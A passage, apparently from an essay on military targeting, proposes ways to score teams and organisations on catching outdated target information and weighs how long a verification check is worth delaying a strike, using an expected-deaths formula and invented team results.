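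Three numbers are enough for a simple score: the share of old items caught, the share of fresh items wrongly rejected, and the median time added to each decision. An old item counts as caught if the participant asks for a new look or declines to act because of its age. Asking for a new look at a fresh item counts as added time and not as a rejection. In an invented exercise with 20 old items and 180 fresh ones, three teams might score as follows:

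| Team | Old items caught | Fresh items wrongly rejected | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 (90%) | 9 (5%) | 20 seconds |
| B | 19 (95%) | 90 (50%) | 5 seconds |
| C | 18 (90%) | 9 (5%) | 6 minutes |

Team B has the highest catch rate because it rejects half of everything. Team C is as accurate as team A. It may be too slow for an ambush but would do well at reviewing buildings before a campaign. Luck can strongly affect the results of small exercises. A team that catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so commanders should combine results from several exercises before ranking teams.

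The same method can test an organisation. Testers could put an outdated building into a training copy of the target database, have an analyst file a correction, and time how long the building takes to come off the strike list. The test would also show where the correction was delayed, which a test of individual operators can't show.

### When delay endangers people

Each of these checks can take time, and the people waiting may be under fire. A check adds delay only if it takes longer than the steps already under way. At Sangin, someone with no other task could have spent three minutes asking about the analyst's doubts during the eight minutes before the authorisation to fire.

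Where a check does hold up a strike, the acceptable wait depends on how old the information is:

longest worthwhile wait = expected deaths that the look prevents / expected deaths per minute of waiting

In the earlier example of a soldier at risk, each minute of waiting added 0.1 expected deaths. A reliable look at the old item would prevent 0.8 expected deaths, so it would be worth waiting up to eight minutes for one. For a fresh item with a 1% chance of being wrong, a look would prevent only 0.02 expected deaths and would be worth a wait of just 12 seconds. A rule that required a two-minute pause for both would cause more expected deaths than it prevented when the data was fresh.

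The objection is much weaker for planned attacks on buildings. A barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, and reviewers can do most of the work months before anyone needs the target. Commanders may reply, sometimes correctly, that a campaign's first day depends on surprise, or that a building holds missiles about to launch. But the claim about missiles is about the present, so it also needs recent evidence, which a database entry from 2013 can't provide.

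A rule can allow a named person to override it in an emergency if that person records the reason and the age of the information. Reviewers could then compare overrides with what happened afterwards. If units override the rule in half of their strikes, either emergencies are common or the time limits are wrong, and the recorded reasons would help reviewers tell which.
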